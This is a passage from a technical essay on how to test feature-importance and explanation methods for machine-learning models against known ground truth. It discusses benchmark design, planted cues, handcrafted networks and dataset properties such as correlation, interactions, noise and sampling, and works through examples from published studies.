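Even if importance should reflect the model, it can be defined in several ways. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the importance of a part of the input by how much the output changes when they remove it. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least one of two features is 1, and both are 1. Setting either feature to 0 to remove it leaves the output at 1, so both get an importance of zero. A Shapley calculation with the same replacement values gives each feature one half, because it averages the effect of removing a feature over both orders in which the two can be removed. Both results describe the model correctly under their own definitions of importance.

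Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this can reverse the outcome of an evaluation. They study faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Two common criteria apply to explanations that select the most important words in a text. Sufficiency measures how much the model's score drops when only the selected words are kept, and a smaller drop is better. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when they are removed, and a larger drop is better.

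Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that a film review is positive. The review contains the words "great", "superb" and "recommend", and the classifier treats "great" and "superb" as interchangeable.

| Words the classifier sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| "recommend" with either of the others | 0.9 |
| "great", "superb" or both, without "recommend" | 0.7 |
| Only "recommend" | 0.6 |

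One explanation selects "great" and another selects "recommend". Keeping only "great" lowers the model's output by 0.2, and keeping only "recommend" lowers it by 0.3, so "great" scores better on sufficiency. Removing "great" does not lower the output, while removing "recommend" lowers it by 0.2, so "recommend" scores better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues show that each of these criteria can also conflict with infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the change in output when the input is perturbed.

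They do not conclude that all choices are equally good. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and these must reflect the actual basis of the decision. This supports using model ground truth, which includes counting a suppressor as important if it changed the decision. But Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons and found that the legal setting justified only some of the choices in it.

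Testers therefore need to define correct importance precisely enough for a reader to work out the expected scores. For data ground truth, they should state whether a feature must be informative by itself or may also be informative in combination with others, and give the causal structure if the expected scores depend on it. For model ground truth, they should identify the model, explain how they change or remove a feature, and specify which change in the output counts. They should also state what users want to conclude from the scores, because that justifies the definition.

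In the normally distributed example, permutation importance violates the statistical association property because it gives 0.51 to feature 2, which is independent of the class. Saying only that the method "is wrong about feature 2" would be too vague to accept or dispute, because it doesn't name the property. The violation is a warning for someone looking for the causes of a disease, but an engineer can still use 0.51 as the amount the squared error would rise if that input turned into random noise.

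## When a method fails, could the trained model be at fault?

The designer of a dataset knows which features determine the label. But many importance methods explain a trained model, and the model may have learned a different rule that fits the same data. If the scores disagree with the designer's rule, the cause could be either the method or the model.

A test of this kind relies on three assumptions: the model learned the intended rule (M), the code computes what the method's definition prescribes (C), and the method has the property (P). Together they imply that the method's score will match the expected one (S). A mismatch therefore shows only that at least one of the three is false:

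$$(M \wedge C \wedge P) \Rightarrow S, \quad\text{so}\quad \neg S \Rightarrow (\neg M \vee \neg C \vee \neg P).$$

Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. He argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because every prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and on other parts of the theory.

The problem hardly arises when mutual information fails on XOR, because mutual information needs no model and anyone can check the arithmetic. It is also minor for the two trees that predict risk from fever and cough, because both are written out in full. It becomes serious with a neural network when nobody can work out its rule from its weights.

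### Two cues for the same label

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on two images, one per class. One image has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other has a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. Either object in an image is enough to identify its class, so at least three rules classify both images correctly.

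| Rule the network might learn | Accuracy with both objects | With only the edge object | With only the centre object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the edge object | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Use the centre object | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Use whichever object is there | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To find out which rule the network had learned, Zhang and colleagues split each image into two, one with only the edge object and one with only the centre object. The network classified both edge images correctly but only one of the two centre images. It must have given both centre images the same label, as it would if it ignored the centre object.

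The designers had intended both objects to matter, so a method that correctly gave all the importance to the edge object would fail a test against that ground truth. One that split the importance equally would pass, even though the network ignores one of the objects.

Two training images are an extreme case and don't show how often networks take such shortcuts. But the problem also affected a published benchmark of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) found that a model could classify these images from the background alone, and concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on the same data. Their model was highly accurate when shown the background alone, the animal alone or both, so an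 explanation that highlighted the animal could also be correct.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect: many models can be equally accurate while using different information.

### What went wrong with graph benchmarks

A graph neural network classifies graphs, such as molecules, or the individual nodes in them. To test explanation methods for these models, researchers often attach a small pattern, or motif, to a random graph and treat the motif as the correct explanation. Faber and colleagues (2021) described several ways this test goes wrong, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises them.

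Suppose every graph contains either motif A or motif B. The model can classify them by detecting only B and answering "A" by default, using a bias term (a constant added to the score of a class). Motif A then has no effect on the output, and a method that doesn't highlight it is right. If a graph contains more evidence than the model needs, no method should be expected to recover all of it. A poorly trained model may not use the motif at all, and some architectures force a model to process other parts of the graph too.

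Methods can also pass for the wrong reason. If the motif always lies next to the node being classified, a method that returns the nearest neighbours will match the ground truth without using the model.

A common benchmark motif is the "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle alone predicts the class almost as well as the whole house. A model that detects only triangles would be accurate, and a correct explanation of it would miss most of the house, which the benchmark treats as the correct answer. The paper proposes searching for the most compact motif that leads a particular model to its prediction. This takes extra computing time, and the tester has to repeat the search for every model.

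Faber and colleagues built three datasets to avoid these problems. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) later introduced a generator with the same aim, after noting that even randomly chosen nodes or edges could recover the ground truth in some older benchmarks. On the generated graphs, leading methods failed when the correct subgraph was large.

### Checking accuracy first

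The easiest remedy is to make sure that the model performs well. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses pictures of circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds. The backgrounds come from the same set for all six classes, so they hold no information about the label, and the models reach about 99% test accuracy. According to the paper, this is good reason to assume that the models rely on the shape.

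That is convincing for the background, but it doesn't establish which part of the shape a model uses. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network could recognise a square by its corners or its straight lines. A method that correctly highlighted only the corners would score lower, because the ground truth covers the whole shape.

*AGOP-IxG* instead leaves out cases that the model gets wrong, because the model may have used other features to reach those answers. On its three tabular datasets, the networks classified about 921, 851 and 840 of 1,000 test rows correctly, and the study scores the methods only on those rows. But a model may also have used other features to reach a right answer, and this filter would remove nothing in the two-image example.

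The networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random noise. To fit the noisy labels, they probably used some of the 14 or 15 irrelevant columns to tell individual rows apart. A method that gives those columns importance might then be right about the network, but the benchmark counts this as an error. On the linear dataset, SHAP gave the irrelevant columns 16% of the total importance, and the study's own method gave them 6.6%. The study's method filters out directions in which the training gradients are small on average. Its lower figure could mean that the method describes the network better, or that the filter hides a real but weak dependence.

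### Making the model depend on a planted cue

A stronger remedy is to change the data so that an accurate model has to use a particular cue. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the species labels with random ones, so the original images held no information about the labels. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A classifier that ignores the alteration would be right only half the time on average.

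A classifier could still do well by luck, but the probability of guessing at least 95% of the 200 test images correctly is below 10⁻⁴³. So a model with accuracy that high must be using the alteration.

The researchers trained 100 such models, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all the importance in those models should fall on the region where the alteration can appear. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance there when the region covered 40% of the image. A method that spread importance evenly would have scored 40%. The methods also did worse on images without a watermark, although its absence is just as informative as its presence. The ground truth therefore has to include every place where a cue could have been, not just the visible cues.

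Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They assigned random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model was more than 97% accurate, so it had to be using these words. Its attention weights, which some researchers interpret as importance scores, gave these words 8.6% of the total, barely above their 7.9% share of the text.

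The random labels are essential, as a short Shapley calculation shows. Let r, between 0.5 and 1, be the probability that an image keeps its original label. Assume that the watermark alone gives the model perfect accuracy, while the original image alone gives at most r. Without any information, accuracy is 0.5. If the watermark arrives first, it adds 0.5, and if it arrives second, it adds at least 1 − r. Averaging over both orders and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives

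$$\text{share of the watermark} \geq \frac{\tfrac12\,(0.5 + 1 - r)}{0.5} = 1.5 - r.$$

When the labels are fully random, r is 0.5 and the watermark's share must be 1. With r = 0.8, any share from 0.7 to 1 is acceptable, and with the original labels, any share from 0.5 to 1 is. The last range is uncertain because a model trained on the original labels could ignore the watermark, in which case the watermark's correct share would be zero.

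However, random labels remove whatever the model would normally have learned about birds, so the test covers only models that depend on one artificial cue. The ground truth also specifies only which region matters, not how importance should be distributed within it. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend such tests as a dry run, in which developers check that their method finds a known cue before they apply it to their real model.

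Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, change some of the labels but none of the inputs. They pick two words at random and give every review that contains both words the label that was less common among those reviews. To check that the trained model has learned this rule, they require it to agree with the rule on at least 90% of the affected reviews. The average agreement was 95%. If the model passes, a good importance method should rank the two words highly.

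A greedy method that repeatedly removes the word with the largest effect on the output was the best or joint best on most of the models whose rules the researchers couldn't inspect. It generally outperformed LIME and SHAP. As a check, the researchers also tested logistic regression and decision trees, which they could inspect. The importances they read directly from those models always identified the two chosen words.

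Even when a model's predictions agree with the rule, we can't tell which of two equivalent words it uses. If "cotton" and "candy" always occur together, a model can learn a rule about one by using the other. The researchers therefore repeat the test with different words. They assume that each method is equally likely to name either word, which gives a 1 in 4 chance in each run that method 1 names the wrong word while method 2 names the right one. The chance of this happening in all n runs is 1/4ⁿ, or about 1 in 1,000 for the five runs they used.

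This argument covers only accidental errors. Suppose the model often relies on a near-duplicate of the planted word. An accurate method would pick the near-duplicate and be scored as wrong. A method that didn't use the model, and just picked the words most closely associated with the changed labels, would still pick the planted word and be scored as right. More runs would make this wrong ranking of the two methods look more reliable.

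*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) reduces the problem by separating the cues. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses small black images that may contain a letter (A, B or none), a large box and a small box, giving 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The training data includes all 12, labelled by the intended rule, such as "answer 1 if both boxes are present". The researchers then test the network on new images of every combination. Some of these images differ in only one object, so the researchers can check whether that object changes the answer.

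The study tested ten methods on seven rules. A method succeeded on a combination of objects if it assigned more than half of its importance to the relevant ones. When the rule depended on one object, most methods succeeded on average, although they did worse when irrelevant objects were also visible. In the five settings where the rule depended on several objects, only one method succeeded on every combination, and it did so for only one rule.

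SMERF still has the default-answer problem that Faber and colleagues described. One of its rules is "answer 0 for A and 1 for B", and images without a letter are left out because the rule gives them no label. A network could learn to detect only B and answer 0 otherwise. It would be right on every combination in the dataset, but A would not affect its output, although it should according to the ground truth. The number of combinations also doubles with each additional object that may be present or absent, so this approach works only for simple scenes.

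### Measuring how the model responds to missing parts

A tester can measure what the model responds to instead of forcing it to learn a particular rule. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth) uses generated images of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To measure how much the beak matters in one image, the researchers render the same bird without a beak and record how far the model's score for the species falls. These drops serve as the ground truth.

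To make the model familiar with such images, Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts among the 50,000 training images. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training labels give those species equal probability. This approach can't be used on an existing model trained without such images.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. The combinations generally found the important areas, but all were weak at ranking the parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth treats a model as if it processed each part separately. Like other measures that remove one feature at a time, this ground truth may therefore assign zero importance to both parts when either can replace the other.

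Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to three other kinds of data and tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species. They converted each silhouette into a time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point along its outline. Removing a wing changes the corresponding stretch of the series. Their third dataset is a table with three numerical features.

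The time series model had a mediocre F1 score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect. The researchers argue that the low score doesn't invalidate the test, because the ground truth comes from the model's own responses. This is an advantage over methods that require high accuracy.

A table has no part like a wing that can be removed, so they instead lower one feature by a single step, 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and record the change in the output. They then add up the overlap between these changes and the importance scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

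| Method | Overlap on the tabular data |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE, which builds a decision tree around the case | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

The gradient method's near-perfect score follows from the choice of ground truth. For a small step,

$$f(x) - f(x - 0.01\,e_j) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

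where eⱼ is 1 for feature j and 0 for the others. The right-hand side is the gradient times a constant, and the constant disappears when the scores are scaled to sum to 1. The test therefore compares the gradient with an approximation of itself.

Integrated gradients measures the change from a reference input, which here is zero. Take the model f = 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.125x₃ and an input where x₁ is 0.1 and the other two features are 0.8.

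| Ground truth | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Share of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower each feature by 0.01 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Set each feature to zero | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |

The gradient matches the first row exactly and integrated gradients matches the second. The overlap between the rows is 1/7 + 2/7 + 1/7, or 0.57. Whichever row the tester uses as ground truth, one method gets a perfect score and the other gets 0.57, although both describe the model correctly.

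This supports the objection that ground truth based on changing the input favours methods that change it in the same way. In FunnyBirds, a method that deleted each part and reported the drop in the score would be right by definition. But a method can remove parts of the input and still do badly. On the time series, RISE, which hides random stretches of the input, had the highest overlap at 0.522. KernelSHAP also replaces parts of the input, but its overlap was 0.007. It treated each of up to 1,251 time points as a separate feature, whereas the ground truth came from removing whole body parts. On the silhouettes, the gradient-based methods scored about 0.38, slightly ahead of methods that hide parts of the image.

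### Setting the weights by hand

The most direct solution is not to train the model at all. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a neural network by hand so that it identifies the most common foreground colour in an image. A colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue. The network recognises a number with ReLU, a standard function that replaces negative values with zero. The formula

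$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

gives 1 for whole numbers above i and 0 for all others. To detect the number 5, the network subtracts I₍>₅₎ from I₍>₄₎, which leaves 1 only when x is 5. A pixel has the right colour if all three of its numbers match, and later layers count these pixels. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore affects the output, and all of them have equal weight.

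Several methods passed or failed depending on their settings. Integrated gradients failed with black as the reference colour, a common default, but passed with the actual background colour, a very dark grey. LIME, which first divides an image into segments, passed with one segmentation program and failed with another. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that supported a class with those that counted against it.

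The researchers also used this network to check a common kind of test that needs no ground truth, which adds or removes pixels and measures how the output changes. They ranked the methods by how well they matched the known answer, and again by each of three such tests. The three test rankings had correlations of 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81 with the ranking by known answer. When the researchers made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do, the correlations fell to 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by training on birds with missing parts.

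A handcrafted model removes doubt about what the model learned, but the code can still be wrong. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small handcrafted networks, each with one kind of behaviour, and trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. In one handcrafted network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't change the prediction and should get no importance. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference input, had an error of 62.9 on this network, compared with zero for every other method.

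The error came from a bug in Captum, a widely used software library. Captum applied a correction step to the final probabilities, but DeepLIFT's designers had recommended applying it to the scores from which the network computes those probabilities. When Lee and colleagues applied the step to those scores, the error fell to zero. On the trained network, the faulty code produced an error of only 0.002, so a test with trained models alone would probably have missed the bug.

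Guidotti (2021) builds classifiers from explicit rules instead of neural networks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that these classifiers can only test methods that work from inputs and outputs, because the classifiers lack the internal structure of a trained network. Gradient methods, for example, need slopes, and a rule that switches between two answers has no slope for them to use.

### Are handcrafted models too unlike trained ones?

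Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both acknowledge that a method might perform differently on a trained network. Zhang and colleagues tried to make their network realistic, giving it 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, which is comparable to a small image classifier. But its colour detector has a sharp peak. For colour 5, the output rises in a straight line from 0 at 4 to 1 at 5, then falls back to 0 at 6. Every pixel of the right colour lies exactly on the peak, where the slope is undefined and the gradient depends on a convention in the software. In a trained network, the important inputs would rarely all lie on such points.

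*XAI-Units* shows how much the choice of model can matter. In one pair of networks, some features cancel the effect of others. The table gives each method's mean squared error against the same ground truth.

| Method | Handcrafted network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Input times gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 |
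| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

The three gradient-based methods have about three times the error of Shapley value sampling on the handcrafted network, but two of them do slightly better than sampling on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation in the handcrafted network reduces the slope of a hidden unit to zero, so these methods miss both features involved. A trained network probably spreads the same behaviour over many units, some of which still have a nonzero slope.

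However, the trained network only approximates the intended rule, since its predictions have a mean squared error of 0.16. The scores in the right-hand column measure agreement with that rule, so a low error there doesn't prove that a method describes the network well.

KernelSHAP has the largest error on both networks, so the choice of network is unlikely to explain this. The more likely cause is that KernelSHAP used too few samples. Lee and colleagues attribute the error to the linear model it fits, but given enough samples, that model yields exact Shapley values even for nonlinear networks, and Shapley value sampling estimates the same quantity with far less error. If too few samples were used, the error comes from how the software was run and is little evidence about Shapley values.

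A handcrafted model may be unusual, but whether that matters depends on the claim being tested. Zhang and colleagues test the claim that a method reaches a minimum level of accuracy on every model in a given class. A single network in that class can refute it, whether its weights were trained or set by hand. A defender can restrict the claim to trained networks, but a claim about "typical trained networks" is too vague for anyone to refute with a counterexample.

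## How does the design of a dataset decide which failures it can show?

A dataset can refute a property only if it contains the situation the property describes. On a dataset without clones, no method can violate the rule that clones get equal scores. Pries and colleagues tested the rule about coarser features on only three of their 28 datasets, and the rule about one decisive feature beside two useless ones on only one. Other researchers have varied the design of their datasets, and the ranking of the methods often changed with it.

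### Dependence between features

When a dataset's features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP give the same scores, so the dataset can't show which version a program computes. It also can't show whether a method credits a feature only because it is correlated with another.

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, made the dependence between features adjustable. In the main experiments with their software library, XAI-Bench, the features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. In the linear dataset, the target is a weighted sum of the features with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the first feature contributes nothing to the sum. That feature is unimportant under every definition of importance when ρ = 0, but when ρ is above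 0 it is associated with the target through the other features. A method that then assigns it importance is incorrect if importance means use in the formula, but correct if importance means association with the target.

Liu and colleagues scored the methods by faithfulness. They replaced each feature with the value expected from the other features, measured how much the model's output changed, and correlated these changes with the importance scores the method gave the features. On the linear dataset with ρ = 0, most methods had a faithfulness above 0.9. Faithfulness generally fell as ρ rose, and LIME's fell by as much as 90% at ρ = 0.99. MAPLE, which uses a random forest to fit a linear model around each case, stayed fairly stable on two of the three datasets.

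Part of this fall comes from the measure itself. If two features have a correlation of 0.99 and one is known, the other keeps only √(1 − 0.99²), or 14%, of its usual spread. Replacing it hardly changes the output, so the changes used as ground truth become small and depend mostly on how far a row deviates from the usual pattern. Liu and colleagues write that faithfulness may be better suited to datasets with less correlated features. LIME's result therefore shows that it disagrees with this measure, but not necessarily that it describes the model badly.

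### Interactions and the number of features

Three of the four kinds of target in XAI-Bench are sums of functions of single features, so they cannot show that a method misses interactions. In the fourth kind, the weights reverse order when the sum of the features is not positive, so the effect of each feature depends on the others.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, controlled interactions more closely. They generated 2,000 formulas and used them as models, without any training. A formula with four features might be

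$$f(x) = x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1},$$

in which x₂ and x₃ play no part. The researchers varied the number of features, the number of interactions and how many features each interaction involved. They tested LIME, SHAP, MAPLE, partial dependence plots and SHAPR, a program that estimates the conditional version of SHAP. If a term involved two features, they added up the method's scores for both and compared the sum with the value of the term.

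Every method's error grew as the formulas gained features and interactions. SHAP had the smallest error, which its definition nearly guarantees. For f = x₁x₂ + x₃, the exact marginal SHAP scores of x₁ and x₂ always add up to x₁x₂ minus its average, and the researchers add the average back before they compare. SHAP's growing error therefore probably comes from estimating the scores, which gets harder with more features. The comparison also can't detect a method that gives all the credit for x₁x₂ to x₁, because dividing the credit differently between x₁ and x₂ would not change the error.

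The same study shows how a difficult design can distort a ranking. LIME failed to produce any explanation for many formulas, and those it could handle with more features were the simpler ones, so it seemed to improve as the number of features grew.

### Redundancy, irrelevant features and noise

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, varied three design choices together across 24 datasets, each with two features and 1,000 rows. The target follows an XOR rule in half of the datasets and, in the other half, a NOT rule that reverses X₁ and ignores X₂. The features have a correlation of 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1, and the researchers flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels.

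The next table gives the models' built-in importances for the NOT rule without flipped labels. The decision tree and the random forest both reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets.

| Correlation | Tree, X₁ | Tree, X₂ | Forest, X₁ | Forest, X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

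When the correlation is 1, the features are redundant because each one determines the other. The tree still uses only X₁, while the forest uses both about equally. A dataset with redundant features can show how a method divides credit between them.

An irrelevant feature gives a clearer test, since its score should be zero under data ground truth. At a correlation of 0, X₂ is irrelevant, but its score from the forest is 0.16. Ayad and colleagues also ran six local methods: LIME, a similar method (local surrogates), three versions of SHAP, and a tree interpreter that follows a case down the tree, as the Saabas method does. LIME and local surrogates gave too much importance to irrelevant features, so the researchers advise against both when the data may contain them. They also advise against the tree interpreter on very noisy data, where its scores varied most.

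Label noise can expose importance scores that reflect accidental patterns. When half the labels are flipped, the target is random. In one such NOT dataset, all of the tree's importance went to X₂, the feature that the rule ignores.

The study's ground truth handles noise badly. Ayad and colleagues multiply the expected scores by the share of flipped labels, so each XOR feature should score 0.125 when they flip 25% of the labels and 0.25 when they flip 50%. Expected importance therefore grows with noise and is higher for random labels than for labels that mostly follow the rule. Ayad and colleagues also rescale each method's two scores to sum to 1, so no method can give both features zero or match the expected scores of 1 and 1 for the NOT rule at a correlation of 1. The advice on irrelevant features is plausible, but the distances from the ground truth are weak evidence for any ranking.

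### How often each value and class occurs

XOR data exposes the flaw in scoring features one at a time only if both features are balanced. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss but X₂ is 1 in 90% of the rows. Y is then the opposite of X₁ in 90% of the rows, and mutual information gives X₁ a score of 0.53 bits instead of 0. X₂ still scores 0, but a tester who only checks whether any feature gets a nonzero score would pass the method.

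The XOR datasets of Ayad and colleagues may have this weakness, because one of their two features has mean 0 and the other has mean 1. If the rule splits both features at zero, the second is positive in 84% of the rows, so the first alone predicts the label with 84% accuracy. With independent features, a tree's built-in importances should be about 0.47 and 0.53, close to the 0.44 and 0.56 in the study. The share of rows with label 1 would also fall from 50% at a correlation of 0 to 34% at a correlation of 1, so a change in a method's scores could come from the correlation or from the class balance.

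A rare class can also make a useful feature look unimportant. For example, a feature might equal 1 in 100 of 1,000 rows, with 40 of those 100 rows in class 1, compared with 10 of the other 900. The feature raises the chance of class 1 from about 1% to 40%, but class 0 is still the best guess for every row. Permutation importance measured by the share of wrong labels is therefore zero. If it were measured by the error in the predicted probabilities, it would be above zero.

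### Image backgrounds

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) varies the task and the background in images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains a T-shaped figure, an L-shaped figure or both.

| Task | Difference between the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the figure multiplies the background instead of adding to it |
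| Moving | A T or an L, at a random position and rotation |
| XOR | Both figures, either with the same sign (both brighter or both darker) or with opposite signs |

The background consists of independent noise in each pixel, smoothed noise or a photograph. Independent noise next to a figure carries no information about the noise inside the figure. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a model can use a pixel beside the figure to remove noise from the figure, which makes that pixel a suppressor. Only a background whose pixels depend on each other in this way can show that a method assigns importance to suppressors.

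The ground truth is the set of pixels in the figures. In the XOR task, this set does not satisfy the statistical association property, because no single pixel is associated with the class.

Clark and colleagues ran 16 methods on three kinds of model. Most methods did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise, and no method was best in every case. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the pattern approach to neural networks, did best on the XOR task but worse when the figures moved.

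The researchers also included four baselines that ignore the model, such as the Laplace filter, which detects edges. With smoothed noise, this filter beat nearly all the methods on the moving and XOR tasks, probably because a smoothed background has few sharp edges apart from those of the figures. A method can therefore do well on these images without describing the model, and a tester would not notice this without the baseline.

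Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the figures in each setting until the classifiers reached at least 80% accuracy, which complicates the comparison between backgrounds. In the multiplicative task, the strength was 0.64 with independent noise and 0.04 with smoothed noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weaker figures may account for some of the lower scores. The XOR task used 0.1 for both backgrounds, so it gives the cleanest comparison. The moving figures needed strengths from 0.375 to 0.6 and stood out clearly, which the researchers consider unlike most realistic images. They suggest fixing the strength and letting the accuracy vary.

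The table below sums up what each choice can bring to light.

| Design choice | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|
| Correlated features | Credit for a feature that the model ignores, or for a suppressor |
| Interaction, such as XOR | Zero scores for features that matter only together |
| Clone | Unequal scores for identical columns, or a higher score after copying |
| Irrelevant feature | A non-zero score for a column without information |
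| Noise features with different numbers of categories | A preference for features with many categories |
| Flipped labels | Scores that describe accidental patterns |
| Rare class | A zero score for a useful feature that never changes the best guess |
| More features | Errors of estimation, and long running times |
| Smoothed image background | Credit for pixels outside the object |

### Exact draws and random draws

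Two datasets can follow the same rule and still differ in how the tester draws the rows. Pries and colleagues fix the count of every combination, which requires a suitable number of rows. For three binary features and an independent binary target, there are 16 combinations. In 1,000 rows, each would have to occur 62.5 times, so the researchers used 2,000 rows, with 125 copies of each. (A target that is very slightly unfair would also have worked with 1,000 rows: 62 copies with Y = 0 and 63 with Y = 1 for each combination of features keep the target independent of them.)

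Even a correct method can fail the test when the data are drawn at random. If a tester draws 1,000 rows of this dataset at random, the method of Pries and colleagues gives each useless feature an average score of about 0.022, more than twice the tolerance of 0.01. The average falls to 0.01 only at about 5,000 rows. The proof that useless features score zero applies to the true probabilities, which a random sample only approximates.

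Exact draws hide failures that depend on chance. For example, the bias of random forests towards noise features with many categories showed up in random samples. An exact table also repeats each row many times, so a test set contains the same rows as the training set, and a model that has only memorised them scores as well as one that has learned the rule. The data can also lose their exact balance when a forest resamples the rows or a program sets some aside for testing, because both steps reintroduce chance.

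### How many rows are enough?

In the earlier example, five ten-valued features were unrelated to the ten-valued target, but each scored about one fifth on a small random sample. The formula for v also gives approximate average scores for larger samples.

| Rows | Score of each useless feature |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 |
| 70,000,000 | 0.01 |

One row for each combination of features is therefore far too few. An exact draw, which contains each of the million combinations of features and target once, gives every feature a score of exactly zero.

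This problem mainly affects methods that consider features jointly. With 100,000 rows, each value of a single feature occurs about 10,000 times, and the feature's own dependency is only about 0.013. A method that scores features one at a time would nearly pass on a sample where the method of Pries and colleagues fails badly.

### Bins, codes and tolerance

Many scores, including those of Pries and colleagues, require a tester to divide a continuous feature into bins. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is 1 if its first decimal digit is odd. The method of Pries and colleagues then scores this one feature as follows:

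| Equal bins | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 |

With five bins, each bin contains one even and one odd digit, so the bin gives no information about whether the digit is odd or even. Two bins give a little information, because the lower half contains two odd digits and the upper half contains three. This is consistent with the proven property that a coarser version of a feature never scores higher, because the boundary at 0.5 splits one of the five bins, so the two-bin feature is not a coarser version of the five-bin one.

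The numbers that stand for the values matter as well. Pries and colleagues define the XOR target as

$$Y = X_1(1-X_2) + X_2(1-X_1).$$

The formula equals XOR if the features are 0 or 1, as they are in the paper's main text. The recipe in the appendix draws them from 1 and 2 instead, so the formula gives 0 when both are 1, −1 when they differ and −4 when both are 2, which is not XOR. Each feature then carries half a bit of information about the target by itself, so the dataset as printed could not expose a method that misses interactions.

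The appendix also gives a different recipe for the probability datasets. It adds 1 to every feature, so the target takes three values instead of two. With p = 0.3, the method of Pries and colleagues would then score the features 0.335 and 0.665 instead of 0.3 and 0.7, a difference well above the tolerance. A tester can avoid such errors by computing the expected scores from the finished dataset as well as from the formula.

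A tolerance usually helps a method pass a test, but it can also make the method fail. When Pries and colleagues test whether only useless features score zero, they count any score between −0.01 and 0.01 as zero. A method that gives a useful feature 0.008 therefore fails, even if all of its scores are that small. The researchers chose datasets in which every feature is either useless or clearly useful. The smallest non-zero score their own method gives in the 28 datasets is 0.1, ten times the tolerance.

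### How the comparison changes the verdict

Even with the same data, model and ground truth, the test result depends on how the tester compares a method's scores with the correct ones. Suppose the correct scores of three features are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a method returns 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The cosine distance between the two sets is zero because it compares only the proportions between the scores, but the Euclidean distance is not, because it also depends on their size.

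| | Scores | Correct order | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0.62 |
| Method B | 0.5, 0.24, 0.26 | No | 0.01 | 0.08 |

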